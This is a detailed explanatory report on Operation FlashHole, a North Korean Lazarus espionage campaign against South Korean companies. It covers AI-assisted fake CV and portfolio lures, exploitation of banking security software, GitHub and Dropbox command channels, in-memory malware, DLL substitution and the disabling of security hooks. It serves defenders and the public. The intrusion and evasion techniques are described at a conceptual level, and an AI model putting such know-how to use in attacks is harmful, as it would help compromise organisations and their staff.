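# AI and post-quantum encryption in North Korean hacking: the Lazarus campaign reported in October 2026

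## What was reported in October 2026, and who is involved

Operation FlashHole is a spying campaign against companies in South Korea. The research team at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, disclosed it around 21 October 2026 and attributes it to Lazarus, the name security companies give to a cluster of hacking teams working for the North Korean state. The general technology press picked up the story because the attackers appear to have used artificial intelligence to prepare fake job-seeker websites, and because one of their programs protected its connection with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

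Almost all public information about the campaign comes from one technical report, Kaspersky's *Dissecting Operation FlashHole, a complex attack by Lazarus*. News sites in several languages retold it over the next ten days, so their articles add little evidence.

Kaspersky has identified at least three victims, which are organisations in construction, software development and the manufacture of equipment for wire communications. The oldest traces date from July 2025, at least fifteen months before the campaign was disclosed. Antipov (2026), whose *GitHub стал командным центром. Касперский раскрыл новую операцию северокорейских хакеров* is the fullest press account, adds that Kaspersky attributes the campaign to Lazarus with moderately high confidence and suspects that the real number of victims is well above three. Kaspersky believes the purpose is espionage. The programs Antipov describes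 are consistent with this, since they collect details about a computer, handle its files and run commands on it, though he mentions no particular stolen document.

### How the story came out

The earliest dated notice is CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила новую кампанию кибершпионажа Lazarus* (2026), which the Russian technology site posted early on 21 October with both AI and post-quantum encryption in the headline. Antipov's article and Europa Press' *El actor de amenazas Lazarus protege su nueva operación maliciosa* (2026) followed a day later. The Spanish news agency wrote mostly about the encryption. On 23 October, Gibson's *Lazarus rises again with new threat campaign* (2026) relayed Kaspersky's announcement in English, with comments from Sojun Ryu, a senior researcher on the Kaspersky team. The story reached furthest beyond the specialist press on 30 October, when Amir's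 *Security experts warn North Korean hackers aren't just using AI* (2026) told TechRadar readers that the hackers were also using "post-quantum" encryption.

Parts of this were older than the coverage suggested. On 12 August, *Lazarus Used Post-Quantum Key Exchange to Deliver Zero-Day* (Mascellino, 2026) had already reported that Lazarus malware used post-quantum methods to protect the delivery of an attack on Windows. The attack exploited a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet.

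Ryu told Gibson's readers that Kaspersky could trace the group's use of such cryptography even further back, to at least September 2024, the year the US standards agency NIST standardised the method. That is ten months before the first known traces of FlashHole, so the evidence presumably comes from other Lazarus malware. Kaspersky considers the campaign a new wave of earlier attacks on at least six South Korean organisations, which it described in *Operation SyncHole*.

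### Lazarus and the North Korean state

Lazarus has been active since at least 2009, according to MITRE's *Lazarus Group* (2017), an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of hacking groups, last revised in July 2026. In its best-known early operation, in November 2014, the group destroyed data on computers at the film studio Sony Pictures Entertainment. MITRE attributes the group to the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence service.

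*Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, by the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun, places the RGB within the General Staff Department of the Korean People's Army, which is under the ruling Workers' Party. samczsun holds the RGB responsible for almost all North Korean cyber warfare, but hacking is only part of its work. Analysts at Google Cloud believe that it has six bureaus, including operations, reconnaissance and foreign intelligence. These are numbered one to seven, with no fourth, probably because the number is taboo.

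The bureau has since changed its name. *Beyond Lazarus*, which the French security company Sekoia wrote with Kudelski Security and published in September 2026, calls it the GRIB, though much of the security literature still uses RGB. A second agency, the former Ministry of State Security (now the NIA), also runs hacking operations.

These agencies value money as much as secrets. According to Sekoia, North Korean hacking grew from about 2014 into a steady source of revenue through bank robberies, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft, and the proceeds help pay for the weapons programmes that sanctions are meant to stop. Nearly all the teams now do some work for profit, in some cases to fund their own spying. Espionage campaigns like FlashHole are therefore only part of what Lazarus teams do, and a company with no secrets of interest to Pyongyang may still have something worth stealing.

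### Why one team has several names

No outside company has a list of North Korea's hackers, so each infers the groups from the attacks it sees, mostly on its own customers' computers. It groups together attacks that share programs, servers or habits, and gives the group a name. A company with different customers sees different attacks and may group them differently, so two names often overlap without meaning exactly the same people.

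The way North Korea organises its hacking units makes this harder. MITRE notes that the units form and re-form as national priorities shift, and that they share staff, servers and malware. Sekoia regards the constant reorganisation as a deliberate way to keep agencies competing for Kim Jong-un's favour, stop any of them from building independent power, and hamper foreign governments that want to attribute attacks or impose sanctions. That motive is hard to confirm from outside, but the effect of the reorganisation is visible in the successive attempts to map the units.

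In 2023, Google Cloud described a fairly clear structure for North Korea's hacking groups before the pandemic. It placed Andariel, APT38, TEMP.Hermit and APT43 (which most others call Kimsuky) under the RGB, and APT37 under the Ministry of State Security. When North Korea closed its borders in 2020, the regime had to change how it ran operations abroad, and the divisions between the groups became less clear.

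Sekoia and Kudelski Security have replaced the former Lazarus umbrella with six clusters, sorted by technique and type of operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea’s Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters*: TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. Famous Chollima is behind the fake IT workers, North Koreans who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. APT38 has probably split into CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, which both now target cryptocurrency businesses.

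Kaspersky uses "Lazarus" more broadly. Its *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (2025), for example, describes BlueNoroff, a team that attacks cryptocurrency firms for money, as a subdivision of Lazarus. Names ending in "Sleet" come from Microsoft, which names hacking groups after weather and reserves sleet for North Korea. The table gives the names that recur in writing about North Korean hackers and AI.

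| Name | What it refers to | Relation to Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | Teams under the RGB that spy, destroy data and steal money | The umbrella name itself |
| Diamond Sleet | Microsoft's name, formerly ZINC | MITRE lists it as another name for Lazarus |
| BlueNoroff | A team that attacks cryptocurrency businesses for money | A subdivision, according to Kaspersky |
| Kimsuky | A team that gathers intelligence; also APT43 | A separate team under the same bureau, according to Google Cloud |
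| Jade Sleet, or TraderTraitor | Microsoft's and the FBI's names for overlapping activity, mainly cryptocurrency theft | One of the six clusters that Sekoia carved out of the old umbrella |
| Onyx Sleet | Microsoft's name for the team that others call Andariel, which both spies and steals | Outside the six clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine |

According to Antipov, Kaspersky attributes FlashHole to Lazarus because of the tools, the multi-stage infection, the choice of targets, and the presence of LPEClient, a program known from earlier Lazarus campaigns. If North Korean units share malware, this is stronger evidence that the North Korean state was involved than that any particular unit was, so "Lazarus" is best read here in Kaspersky's broad sense.

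### The vocabulary of the attack

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the person whose computer it runs on. A backdoor is malware that gives an outsider lasting, hidden access to a computer and lets them run commands on it.

To get malware onto a computer, attackers usually need someone inside to make a mistake. In ordinary phishing, they send the same deceptive message to thousands of people and hope a few will be careless. In spear-phishing, they write a message for one chosen person or organisation. The FlashHole spear-phishing emails linked to websites that the attackers had made for the individual target. The message or website that leads the victim to make the mistake is called the lure.

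The first program to arrive is often small and does little except fetch the next one. The malicious program that a stage delivers is called its payload, and a long attack may have several, each loading the next. Attackers do this partly to protect their better tools, which they can hold back until they know what sort of computer they have reached.

Attackers send orders to an infected computer and receive data from it through a command-and-control channel. The infected computer usually opens this channel, because company networks tend to block connections from outside but let their own machines reach the web. Attackers therefore prefer to put the other end somewhere that won't attract attention. Some of the FlashHole programs received orders through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, so their traffic looked much like a software developer's.

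A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its makers train it on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write an email, a CV or the code of a web page on request. Other models, trained on pictures, produce images, including photographs of people who do not exist. These tools are useful to someone who writes lures in a foreign language.

Post-quantum cryptography changes only one part of encryption. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. This is fast and strong, but both computers need the key before they start, and if one sent it to the other unprotected, anyone listening on the line could copy it.

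Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. A computer shares its public key with anyone and keeps the matching private key secret. Only the private key can decrypt what others encrypt with the public key. The method is slow, so software generally uses it at the start of a connection to agree on a shared secret key, a step called the key exchange, and then switches to symmetric encryption for the data.

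The most widely used public-key methods, such as RSA, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time but a large enough quantum computer could. Such a computer would threaten the key exchange far more than symmetric encryption. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable problems with ones that should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The FlashHole malware uses a post-quantum method, ML-KEM, for its key exchange.

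Post-quantum methods are ordinary software that runs on ordinary computers, so the attackers did not need a quantum computer. In FlashHole, the methods ran on the victims' Windows machines. The attackers did not have to invent any mathematics either, because NIST publishes the standard for anyone to use. Kaspersky said, in a comment quoted by Europa Press, that the group seems to have adopted the stronger cryptography faster than many legitimate security products. The comparison is a little unfair, because the maker of a commercial product has to keep it working with other people's systems, whereas Lazarus writes the software at both ends of the connection and can change it at any time.

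### Two claims in one headline

The AI and post-quantum encryption paired in TechRadar's headline did separate jobs at different stages of the attack. AI seems to have helped with the lure, before any computer was infected. To convince targets, the fake sites showed the CV or portfolio of an invented professional, and one included an AI-made photograph. ML-KEM, the post-quantum method, was used only after the break-in, when LPEClient was already running on the victim's machine and had to agree on a key with the attackers' server before downloading more malware.

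The use of AI and the post-quantum encryption did not depend on each other. The hackers could have built the websites by hand and still used the same key exchange, or used AI-made websites to deliver malware with older encryption. Antipov and Gibson both describe AI being used on the websites, but neither says it wrote the malware or chose the cryptography. Amir notes in a subheading that the encryption "won't hide the malware itself." A key exchange protects data travelling between two computers, but a program running on one of them can still be inspected there.

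The evidence for the post-quantum encryption is also firmer than the evidence for the use of AI. ML-KEM is a published algorithm with fixed steps and parameters, so an analyst with a copy of LPEClient can find it in the code. Nobody outside the group saw the websites being made, so Kaspersky infers the use of AI from how the finished pages look. The press accounts use more cautious wording for this claim. Antipov writes that AI "probably" helped with some of the lures, and Gibson writes that the researchers "believe" the attackers used it to tailor the sites to their targets.

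## How AI was used in the fake job-seeker websites

Researchers have described two FlashHole lures. One was the CV of a senior developer of network appliances, such as firewalls, and the other was an interior designer's portfolio.

The attackers put both websites on GitHub Pages, a free service that turns the files in a GitHub account into a public website. They didn't have to rent a server or register a web address, and their links used a domain that companies rarely block. Many real programmers keep their CVs on GitHub Pages, so the developer's page would have looked normal there, though the interior designer's portfolio was a little more unusual.

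The account that hosted the CV dates from September 2025, according to Gibson. The attackers also used it as a command-and-control channel, so anyone who found either the CV or the channel could find the other. A more careful team would have used separate accounts. The oldest traces of the campaign predate the account by two months, so this page cannot have been the first lure.

### How targets reached the pages

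Each spear-phishing email linked to a page tailored to its recipient. The two professions fit the known victims quite well, since a communications equipment manufacturer might hire a network-appliance developer and a construction company might work with an interior designer. This pairing is a guess, because neither Antipov nor Gibson reports which page went to which company.

If the emails went to managers or recruiters, the usual advice to avoid links from strangers would have been hard to follow, because opening strangers' CVs is part of their job.

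Kaspersky thinks that merely visiting a page may have started the infection, through security software that many South Koreans have to install. If so, the websites, unlike most lures, did not have to persuade anyone to download a file or type a password. Recipients only had to click once in the email and see nothing on the page that made them alert the IT department. This limits how much AI-made content can have contributed to the break-ins, unless AI also wrote the emails, which neither Antipov nor Gibson suggests.

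### The portrait

The CV came with a photograph of the supposed candidate. Antipov suspects that AI made it because the file had no metadata and the picture showed signs of AI generation.

Metadata here means the information that a camera or phone writes into an image file, such as the camera model and the time of the shot. A generated picture lacks these details because no camera took it, but many real photographs lack them too, so the missing metadata is very weak evidence that AI made the picture. Social networks and messaging apps commonly strip metadata from uploads, and image editors can drop it on export. A portrait that the attackers had copied from a real person's online profile would probably have arrived without any. Spies also have good reason to delete it themselves. A label from an image generator would have been much better evidence. Some generators write one into their files,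 but taking a screenshot is enough to remove it.

The visual signs are more informative. Fadda (2026), in *FlashHole*, describes the face's features as slightly unnatural. This is limited evidence that the face was generated, because most people are bad at spotting generated faces.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people, some of them "super-recognisers" with an exceptional memory for faces. Without training, ordinary participants identified 31% of the generated faces as fake, and super-recognisers 41%. Both groups did worse than chance because the fakes tended to look more real to them than the real faces. A few minutes of training on typical faults, such as badly drawn hair or the wrong number of teeth, raised the rates to 51% and 64%. The faces came from an older type of generator, and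 newer ones make different mistakes.

In a larger experiment, reported in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time and did best on portraits. This score is not directly comparable with the 31% because the quiz mixed real and generated pictures of many kinds and gave credit for recognising the real ones.

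Software is also unreliable at detecting fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, whereas earlier tests had mostly used fakes made in laboratories. Open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than in earlier tests on a standard measure of how well they separate fake from real. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

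Kaspersky's researchers are more like those analysts than like the quiz players, and they knew that the page belonged to hackers. A portrait on a hackers' page is more likely to be fake, but knowing who runs the page also encourages people to see flaws. A real photograph can look unnatural after heavy compression or retouching, and South Korean applicants often use retouched studio portraits on their CVs. The attackers may also have started with a real face and used AI to change it. Nisos' *DPRK IT Worker Tradecraft Between 2022 and 2025* reports that North Korean IT workers have done this for their false identities.

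AI probably made or altered the portrait, since attackers have few easier ways to get the face of a person who doesn't exist. But Gibson's article calls it an "AI-generated photograph", which is more certain than the reported evidence supports. Neither Gibson nor Antipov names the tool, whereas Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) identifies ChatGPT in a separate case.

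### The portfolio

The evidence of AI use on the interior designer's site is in the text. Antipov writes that the portfolio was full of strange details and random company names. Language models produce this sort of material when asked for a designer's past projects, readily inventing plausible-sounding clients with no connection to each other or to the designer's supposed career.

Ordinary website templates produce it too. Portfolio templates usually come with sample projects and made-up clients, and people in a hurry leave some of them in. Lazarus has apparently used templates before. In SyncHole, the campaign before FlashHole, infected computers communicated with fake car-rental websites built from public templates, according to *Lazarus APT Group Strikes Again with Operation SyncHole*.

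Searching published templates for the portfolio's text and company names could test whether AI wrote them. A match would largely explain them without AI. If nothing matched, and the odd details were specific to this designer, a language model would be the better explanation. Neither Antipov nor Gibson mentions such a search. The attackers may also have asked a model to fill in a template. As reported, the portfolio is weaker evidence of AI use than the portrait.

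Accounts also differ on who tailored the pages to their targets. Gibson credits AI, while Antipov reports Kaspersky's view that the attackers started with a draft and reworked it by hand for each target. Both accounts could be true if AI produced a rough page for the right profession and a person corrected it, but Gibson attributes more of the work to AI. Antipov's account is more specific and explains the leftover mistakes at least as well, since a person editing a draft can miss some of them. He does not report what Kaspersky based this view on. GitHub normally keeps an edit history for a site's files, which could have shown a page changing in stages if the researchers had access to it.

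### Dream Job before generative AI

The fake CV continues a long-standing practice of using fake identities. MITRE dates the original Operation Dream Job from September 2019 to August 2020, at least two years before ChatGPT was released, and lists setting up fake social media and email accounts among the operation's techniques.

*Operation 'Dream Job'* (2020), by the Israeli security company ClearSky, describes the work behind those accounts. The attackers researched their targets, created fictitious recruiters on LinkedIn, wrote to people's private email addresses and kept in touch by phone and WhatsApp. ClearSky estimated that they had infected several dozen organisations. The malware often came in a document. *Operation Dream Job by Lazarus* (2021), by Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, covers a program called Torisma that spread through malicious Word files.

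So Lazarus could already fool professionals with invented people. In FlashHole, the attackers posed as a job seeker instead of a recruiter, but Lazarus still uses fake recruitment too. The Dream Job wave that Mascellino covered in August 2026 approached employees of defence companies with fake jobs. Its lures included malicious PDFs and imitation websites, and some of the sites reached the top of search results, according to TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google*.

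AI mainly makes each new persona easier to create. Attackers without an image generator usually have to steal somebody's photograph, and a suspicious recipient may find the original with a reverse image search, which isn't possible with a generated face. AI also reduces the time and skill required. Unit 42's *가짜 얼굴* ("fake face", 2025) reports that a researcher at the American security company Palo Alto Networks with no experience of image manipulation built a false identity for live video interviews in about 70 minutes. A still portrait and a page of text are much easier to produce.

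AI's help with language matters less here than in most phishing. The early Dream Job recruiters had to write convincing English to engineers, but FlashHole's targets were South Korean and the attackers presumably speak Korean. Still, North and South Korean usage differ, especially in technical and commercial vocabulary, where South Koreans use many English loanwords. A language model trained largely on South Korean text would help a North Korean writer avoid wording that reveals his origin.

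Much of the labour still fell to people, who had to choose the companies, find the right employees and their addresses, and decide which invented professional each employee would want to hear from. Preparing accounts also takes work. Antipov reports that the attackers presumably registered their GitHub accounts through hijacked mailboxes. McKenzie (2026), who infiltrated a North Korean IT-worker team, reports in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* that a new recruit had two to three weeks to build up the accounts for her personas.

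There is also little sign that the attackers used AI to work on a larger scale. Kaspersky has confirmed fewer victims in FlashHole than in SyncHole. Both counts are minimums, and the attackers may have made many pages that nobody has found. But in the known cases, the attackers seem to have carefully chosen a small number of targets, as Lazarus did before.

### From signs of AI to "using AI"

Many news outlets emphasized AI more than Kaspersky did in its own account of FlashHole. The title, summary and 16 keywords of Kaspersky's technical report do not mention AI, although the keywords include "post-quantum cryptography". Haberler's Turkish report, *Kaspersky, Lazarus’un yapay zeka ve kuantum sonrası şifrelemeli saldırısını buldu* (2026), put AI in its headline a day after the announcement. A month later, in Colombia, Semana's *Falsos perfiles laborales e imágenes creadas con IA* (2026) referred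 to AI-generated photographs, though the earlier accounts describe only one.

| Coverage | Date in 2026 | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CNews | 21 October | "With the use of AI" in the headline, "signs" of AI use in the text |
| Haberler | 22 October | The campaign uses AI, stated as fact |
| Europa Press | 22 October | No mention |
| Gibson | 23 October | One AI-generated photograph as fact, AI-tailored websites as the researchers' belief |
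| Amir | 30 October | Hackers "using AI", stated as fact in the headline |
| Semana | 23 November | AI-generated photographs, stated as fact |

The phrase "using AI" is probably true of FlashHole, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI wrote the malware or carried out the attack. Neither Antipov nor Gibson reports any evidence of either. Kaspersky's broadest statement comes from Ryu, who says in Gibson's article that the findings suggest Lazarus is "bringing AI into its long-established playbook". Ryu based this on earlier investigations as well as FlashHole.

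The malware's age also makes it less likely that AI played a large role in writing it. Fadda reports that three of its main components, TechHub, Cubridge and TouchShift, had already appeared in Dream Job attacks in 2022 and 2023, when AI coding tools were far weaker than they are now. His dates are not entirely reliable, since he puts Kaspersky's publication of SyncHole in January 2026 instead of April 2025. If he is right about the components, people probably wrote the original versions, though AI could have helped with later updates.

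## From the fake website to a controlled computer

Opening the web page with the fake CV or portfolio would not normally be enough to infect a computer, because browsers run a page's code in a sandbox, a restricted area where the code cannot install programs or read the user's files. Kaspersky thinks the attackers got around the browser through INISAFE CrossWeb EX V3, a security program that many South Koreans have on their computers.

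### A security program as the way in

Initech, a financial security company in the South Korean telecoms group KT, makes CrossWeb EX. People use it to log in to websites and sign documents with joint certificates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)*. A joint certificate is a digital file that banks and public agencies accept as proof of identity. A bank's web page cannot open this file from inside the browser's sandbox, so a program outside the browser has to do the signing.

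Kaspersky explained in its SyncHole report that South Korean banking and government websites require visitors to install programs of this kind. Some handle certificates, and others stop malware from recording what the user types. They run constantly in the background to work with the browser. Someone who installed one to file a tax return may still have it running months later on the computer they use to read job applications.

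A helper program accepts requests from web pages and acts on them outside the sandbox. If it handles some requests badly, a malicious page may be able to use it to start other software. The attackers can be fairly sure that a South Korean target has at least one such program installed.

North Korean hackers had exploited CrossWeb EX before. In March 2023 the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency, warned that they were attacking computers that had an outdated version of the program. The Asia Business Daily reported that the victims included public institutions and companies in defence and biotechnology. The South Korean security company AhnLab linked abuse of the program to Lazarus in *Initech Product (INISAFE CrossWEB) Security Update Recommendation*.

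Initech had fixed the flaw, but AhnLab found that the attacks continued against computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Lazarus broke into other organisations' web servers and used them to distribute the malware. AhnLab told users to uninstall the vulnerable version and install the latest one.

AhnLab's *Lazarus Threat Group Exploiting Vulnerability of Korean Finance Security Solution* lists three South Korean products besides CrossWeb EX that the group exploited: MagicLine4NX, the web security program VestCert, and TCO!Stream, which companies use to manage their computers. Lazarus had zero-days for VestCert and TCO!Stream, so even keeping them up to date would not have helped at first.

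It is unclear which flaw the attackers used in FlashHole. Gibson writes only of a "potential vulnerability" in CrossWeb EX. She also mentions an earlier security advisory that confirmed a vulnerability in the financial security software, but she does not identify the advisory, which may or may not be the 2023 warning. If the attackers used the 2023 flaw, their victims were running software more than two years out of date, and an update would have closed this route. A newer flaw could have exposed even people who kept the software up to date.

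### Why the trigger is unconfirmed

Antipov reports that Kaspersky has not established exactly when the malicious code started running, but has moderately high confidence that visiting the page set off the infection through CrossWeb EX.

Among the press accounts, only Fadda's says that the page loaded a malicious script from another address, disguised as jQuery, a code library so widely used that anyone glancing through the page's code would expect to see it. Fadda makes mistakes about SyncHole, so this detail needs some caution, but it would fit the rest of the story. The email would lead to the page, the page would load the script, and the script would use CrossWeb EX to start the first piece of malware.

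The step from the script to CrossWeb EX is the hardest to prove. Ideally, researchers would capture the exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, and watch it work on a test computer. Attackers can prevent this by sending the exploit only to chosen visitors or by removing it after a successful infection. In SyncHole, the attackers used a script on the server to select the visitors they wanted and redirect them to another site.

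Kaspersky had the same difficulty in SyncHole with Cross EX, a program that helps South Korean security software work in different browsers. Despite the similar name, it is not the program suspected in FlashHole. Kaspersky never worked out exactly how the attackers exploited Cross EX, but concluded from indirect evidence that it probably had a flaw. The malware had started from the Cross EX process in the same way at every victim, and all the infections fell between November 2024 and February 2025. The infected computers had the newest version of the program, which suggested that its maker had not yet fixed the flaw.

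That conclusion held up fairly well. South Korea's computer emergency response team, KrCERT, posted an advisory about Cross EX, whose maker had fixed vulnerabilities while Kaspersky was investigating. But Kaspersky had only medium confidence that the attackers' website had run a script against the program. It is slightly more confident about the corresponding step of FlashHole, though neither Antipov nor Gibson says what evidence explains the difference.

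### Six programs

Once the attackers were in, they started several programs one after another. The table lists them in the order that Antipov gives. Gibson describes TouchHub and ClientHub as "previously undocumented", which means that nobody had published an analysis of them, though they could be years old.

| Program | Known before FlashHole? | Reported function |
|---|---|---|
| TechHub | Yes, since 2022–23 according to Fadda | Sends details of the computer to the attackers and receives commands through GitHub |
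| TouchHub | No | Works with ClientHub to install more malware, run commands and communicate with the attackers |
| TouchShift | Yes, since 2022–23 according to Fadda | None given separately |
| ClientHub | No | Same as TouchHub; one version receives commands through Dropbox |
| LPEClient | Yes, in an older version | Profiles the computer, then downloads and runs the next program |
| Cubridge | Yes, since 2022–23 according to Fadda | Loads further tools, handles files and running programs, and executes code |

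TechHub gave the attackers initial information about the computer and a way to send it commands. The roles of the next three programs are less clear. Gibson describes TouchHub and ClientHub together, without saying what each one did. TouchShift may have helped load a later program, but this is a guess based on its place in the middle of the sequence.

Gibson writes that the new version of LPEClient then collects more detailed information about the computer, including its security software and the protections built into Windows. It compresses and encrypts the results and sends them to the attackers, who can use them to decide whether the computer is worth more effort and whether its security software is likely to catch their next tool. LPEClient also carries out the post-quantum key exchange before it downloads more malware.

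Cubridge, the last of the six, has the functions a spy would need most. It can work with the victim's files, control running programs and bring in other tools for a particular job.

TechHub and LPEClient both send the attackers information about the computer, and several of the programs can run whatever the attackers send. This overlap probably helps the attackers keep their access, because a defender who finds and removes one program may miss another. Lazarus also switched programs during the SyncHole campaign. After Kaspersky acted quickly to help the first victim, the group replaced ThreatNeedle, the backdoor it had used there, with another called SIGNBT and attacked a wider range of targets.

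The press accounts give few details about what the attackers did next in FlashHole. In SyncHole, Kaspersky could follow the commands the attackers sent to infected computers. Somebody evidently typed them by hand, because one command for stopping a program contained a mistake that would be unlikely in an automated script. The attackers gathered information about the system and searched the network for more valuable computers.

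To reach those computers, they exploited Innorix Agent, a South Korean file-transfer program required for some financial and administrative tasks. They sent a request that looked legitimate to the program on the second computer, and it downloaded the malware. One employee's visit to a website could so lead to the infection of a colleague's computer. Neither Antipov nor Gibson reports that the FlashHole attackers spread through a network in this way, though the programs they installed would have let them try.

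### Running in memory

A program normally sits on the disk as a file, and Windows copies it into memory, the computer's fast temporary storage, to run it. Antivirus software can check the file when it arrives, and investigators can copy the disk and search it weeks later. According to Antipov, the FlashHole malware wrote as little as possible to the disk and ran its main components directly in memory. Since memory empties when the computer shuts down, investigators may find very little of the malware after a restart.

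For the same reason, the attackers needed something on the disk that would start the infection again. If all of their malware had been in memory, the victim could have removed it by turning the computer off. The attackers hid the part on the disk by substituting a DLL.

A DLL is a file of shared code that Windows programs load when they need it. If attackers put a malicious DLL where a legitimate program will look for the real one, the program loads the malicious one instead. Windows, and perhaps the security software, then treats it as a trusted program running as usual. Lazarus used the same method in SyncHole, placing a legitimate program and a malicious DLL side by side on each new computer it wanted to infect.

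Malware in memory still has to call Windows functions to do things such as open a file or start another program. Many security products monitor these calls through hooks, small detours inserted into the functions to inspect each call first. Gibson writes that the new LPEClient tries to disable one of these hooks and also changes the protections on areas of memory. Whether this works presumably depends on the security product, which may be one reason why LPEClient lists what is installed.

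### GitHub as a message board

TechHub used the interface GitHub provides for other software to connect to a private repository, a project folder that only authorised accounts can open. It therefore did not need to contact a server belonging to the attackers.

The attackers and the infected computers exchanged messages through the repository. According to Antipov, each computer received its own identifier. TechHub created a task in the repository, exchanged encryption keys with the attackers, posted information about the system and waited for commands. The task was probably what GitHub calls an issue, a discussion thread programmers normally use for a bug or a planned change. The attackers could open the repository from anywhere, see which computers had posted there and leave a command for a specific one.

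Kaspersky found at least three main repositories and one in reserve, all made to resemble normal projects. Outsiders cannot see into a private repository, so this disguise would mainly have helped if GitHub's staff or automated checks had examined the repositories.

The traffic was already inconspicuous on the victim's network. Connections to GitHub are encrypted, so a company's firewall can usually detect that a computer is connected to GitHub but not what it is sending. TechNadu's *DPRK Phishing Campaigns Exploit GitHub C2 to Target Users in South Korea* makes the same point about a separate North Korean campaign, in which malware posted lists of running programs and other system details to private repositories.

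How well the traffic blends in depends on the victim, though. A software company can't easily block GitHub, because its programmers use it all day. Few employees at a construction company have any reason to use it, so a personnel department computer that contacts GitHub every few minutes would look odd to anyone who checked.

The arrangement also has disadvantages for the attackers. GitHub can close their accounts and may have records of who logged in. The malware also needs a credential to open a private repository. In the campaign that TechNadu covers, the attackers put access tokens, which work like passwords, in the malware, where an analyst with a copy can find them. The same may be true of TechHub. That would help explain how Kaspersky knows so much about what happened inside private repositories, but Antipov does not say how it found out.

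Lazarus had been using GitHub for years, although Antipov calls the GitHub channel the most unusual part of FlashHole. In January 2022, *North Korea-linked Lazarus APT used Windows Update client and GitHub in recent attacks* (Paganini, 2022) relayed a finding by the security company Malwarebytes that the group was using GitHub as a command-and-control server. Later that year, *VSingle malware that obtains C2 server information from GitHub* (JPCERT/CC, 2022) described a Lazarus program with three built-in server addresses. If none of them responded, VSingle looked up new ones on GitHub, whereas TechHub communicated with the attackers entirely through GitHub.

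### Dropbox and hacked websites

One version of ClientHub could also receive commands through Dropbox, the file-storage service. MITRE reports that Lazarus had already used Dropbox in Operation Dream Job. Dropbox traffic is also encrypted, and in an office without programmers it would attract less attention than GitHub traffic.

Other FlashHole components contacted legitimate websites that the attackers had hacked. Lazarus also did this in SyncHole, where Kaspersky found that most of the command-and-control servers were hacked South Korean sites. A small company's website has an ordinary history and real visitors, so it is less likely than a newly registered address to appear on a list of suspicious sites. But its owner can remove the attackers at any time, even by accident while updating the software.

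That may be why Lazarus made an exception for LPEClient in SyncHole. Kaspersky believes that the group rented a server for LPEClient because it relies on the program to deliver other malware and wanted full control of the connection. The press accounts do not say whether the LPEClient server in FlashHole was rented or hacked.

Because the attackers used several channels, blocking any one would not have cut them off. If GitHub had deleted all four repositories, a computer that was also running the Dropbox version of ClientHub would still have received commands.

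### How FlashHole relates to SyncHole

Kaspersky discovered SyncHole in November 2024 and found victims in software, IT, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and telecommunications. It published its report in April 2025, three months before the first known traces of FlashHole.

Fadda writes that Kaspersky has medium-high confidence in the link between the two campaigns. He also writes that both used GitHub Pages sites with false CVs or portfolios, but this does not match Kaspersky's account of SyncHole. Kaspersky says the SyncHole attackers hacked real South Korean news sites and redirected victims from them to a malicious page. Security researchers call this a watering-hole attack. Kaspersky also uses the term for FlashHole, although the attackers in that campaign sent people to the page by email instead of waiting for them to visit.

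| | SyncHole | FlashHole |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2024 to February 2025 for the main infections | From at least July 2025 |
| How victims reached the malicious page | Redirected from hacked news sites | Links in spear-phishing emails |
| Program probably exploited | Cross EX | INISAFE CrossWeb EX V3 |
| Main malware | ThreatNeedle, wAgent, SIGNBT, COPPERHEDGE, LPEClient | TechHub, TouchHub, TouchShift, ClientHub, LPEClient, Cubridge |
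| Control channels | Mostly hacked South Korean websites | GitHub, Dropbox, hacked websites |
| Known victims | At least six | At least three |

In both campaigns, a web page probably exploited software that South Koreans install for banking or government services, and the malware then ran mainly in memory. But LPEClient is the only named program that appears in both lists. "New wave" is a reasonable description if it means that the same attackers came back with a similar plan, not that they simply resumed the old operation.

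Some of the changes may be a response to the SyncHole report. The makers of the exploited programs had fixed the flaws by the time the report came out, so the attackers needed another way in. They could also expect security companies to be looking for the malware Kaspersky had described. This is speculation, since Lazarus has many tools and regularly changes them anyway.

Kaspersky had warned in the SyncHole report that such attacks would continue. It said that many South Korean software makers had already suffered break-ins, and that attackers who steal a product's source code can search it for new flaws. One of the FlashHole victims develops software. Neither Antipov nor Gibson identifies its products or reports that the attackers took any code, but breaking into such a company could give attackers a route to its customers as well as access to its own secrets.

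South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also warned about attacks of this kind. Their joint advisory, *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks*, describes North Korean attacks on software that governments, financial institutions and defence companies use around the world.

### How strong is the case against Lazarus?

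Some of Kaspersky's reasons for naming Lazarus are stronger than others. The choice of targets and the multi-stage infection are weak evidence, because many intelligence services would like to know what a South Korean maker of communications equipment is working on, and skilled hackers of all kinds use several stages and run their malware in memory. The probable use of CrossWeb EX points more specifically to Lazarus, which has exploited it before, but other groups could have read the public warnings about it.

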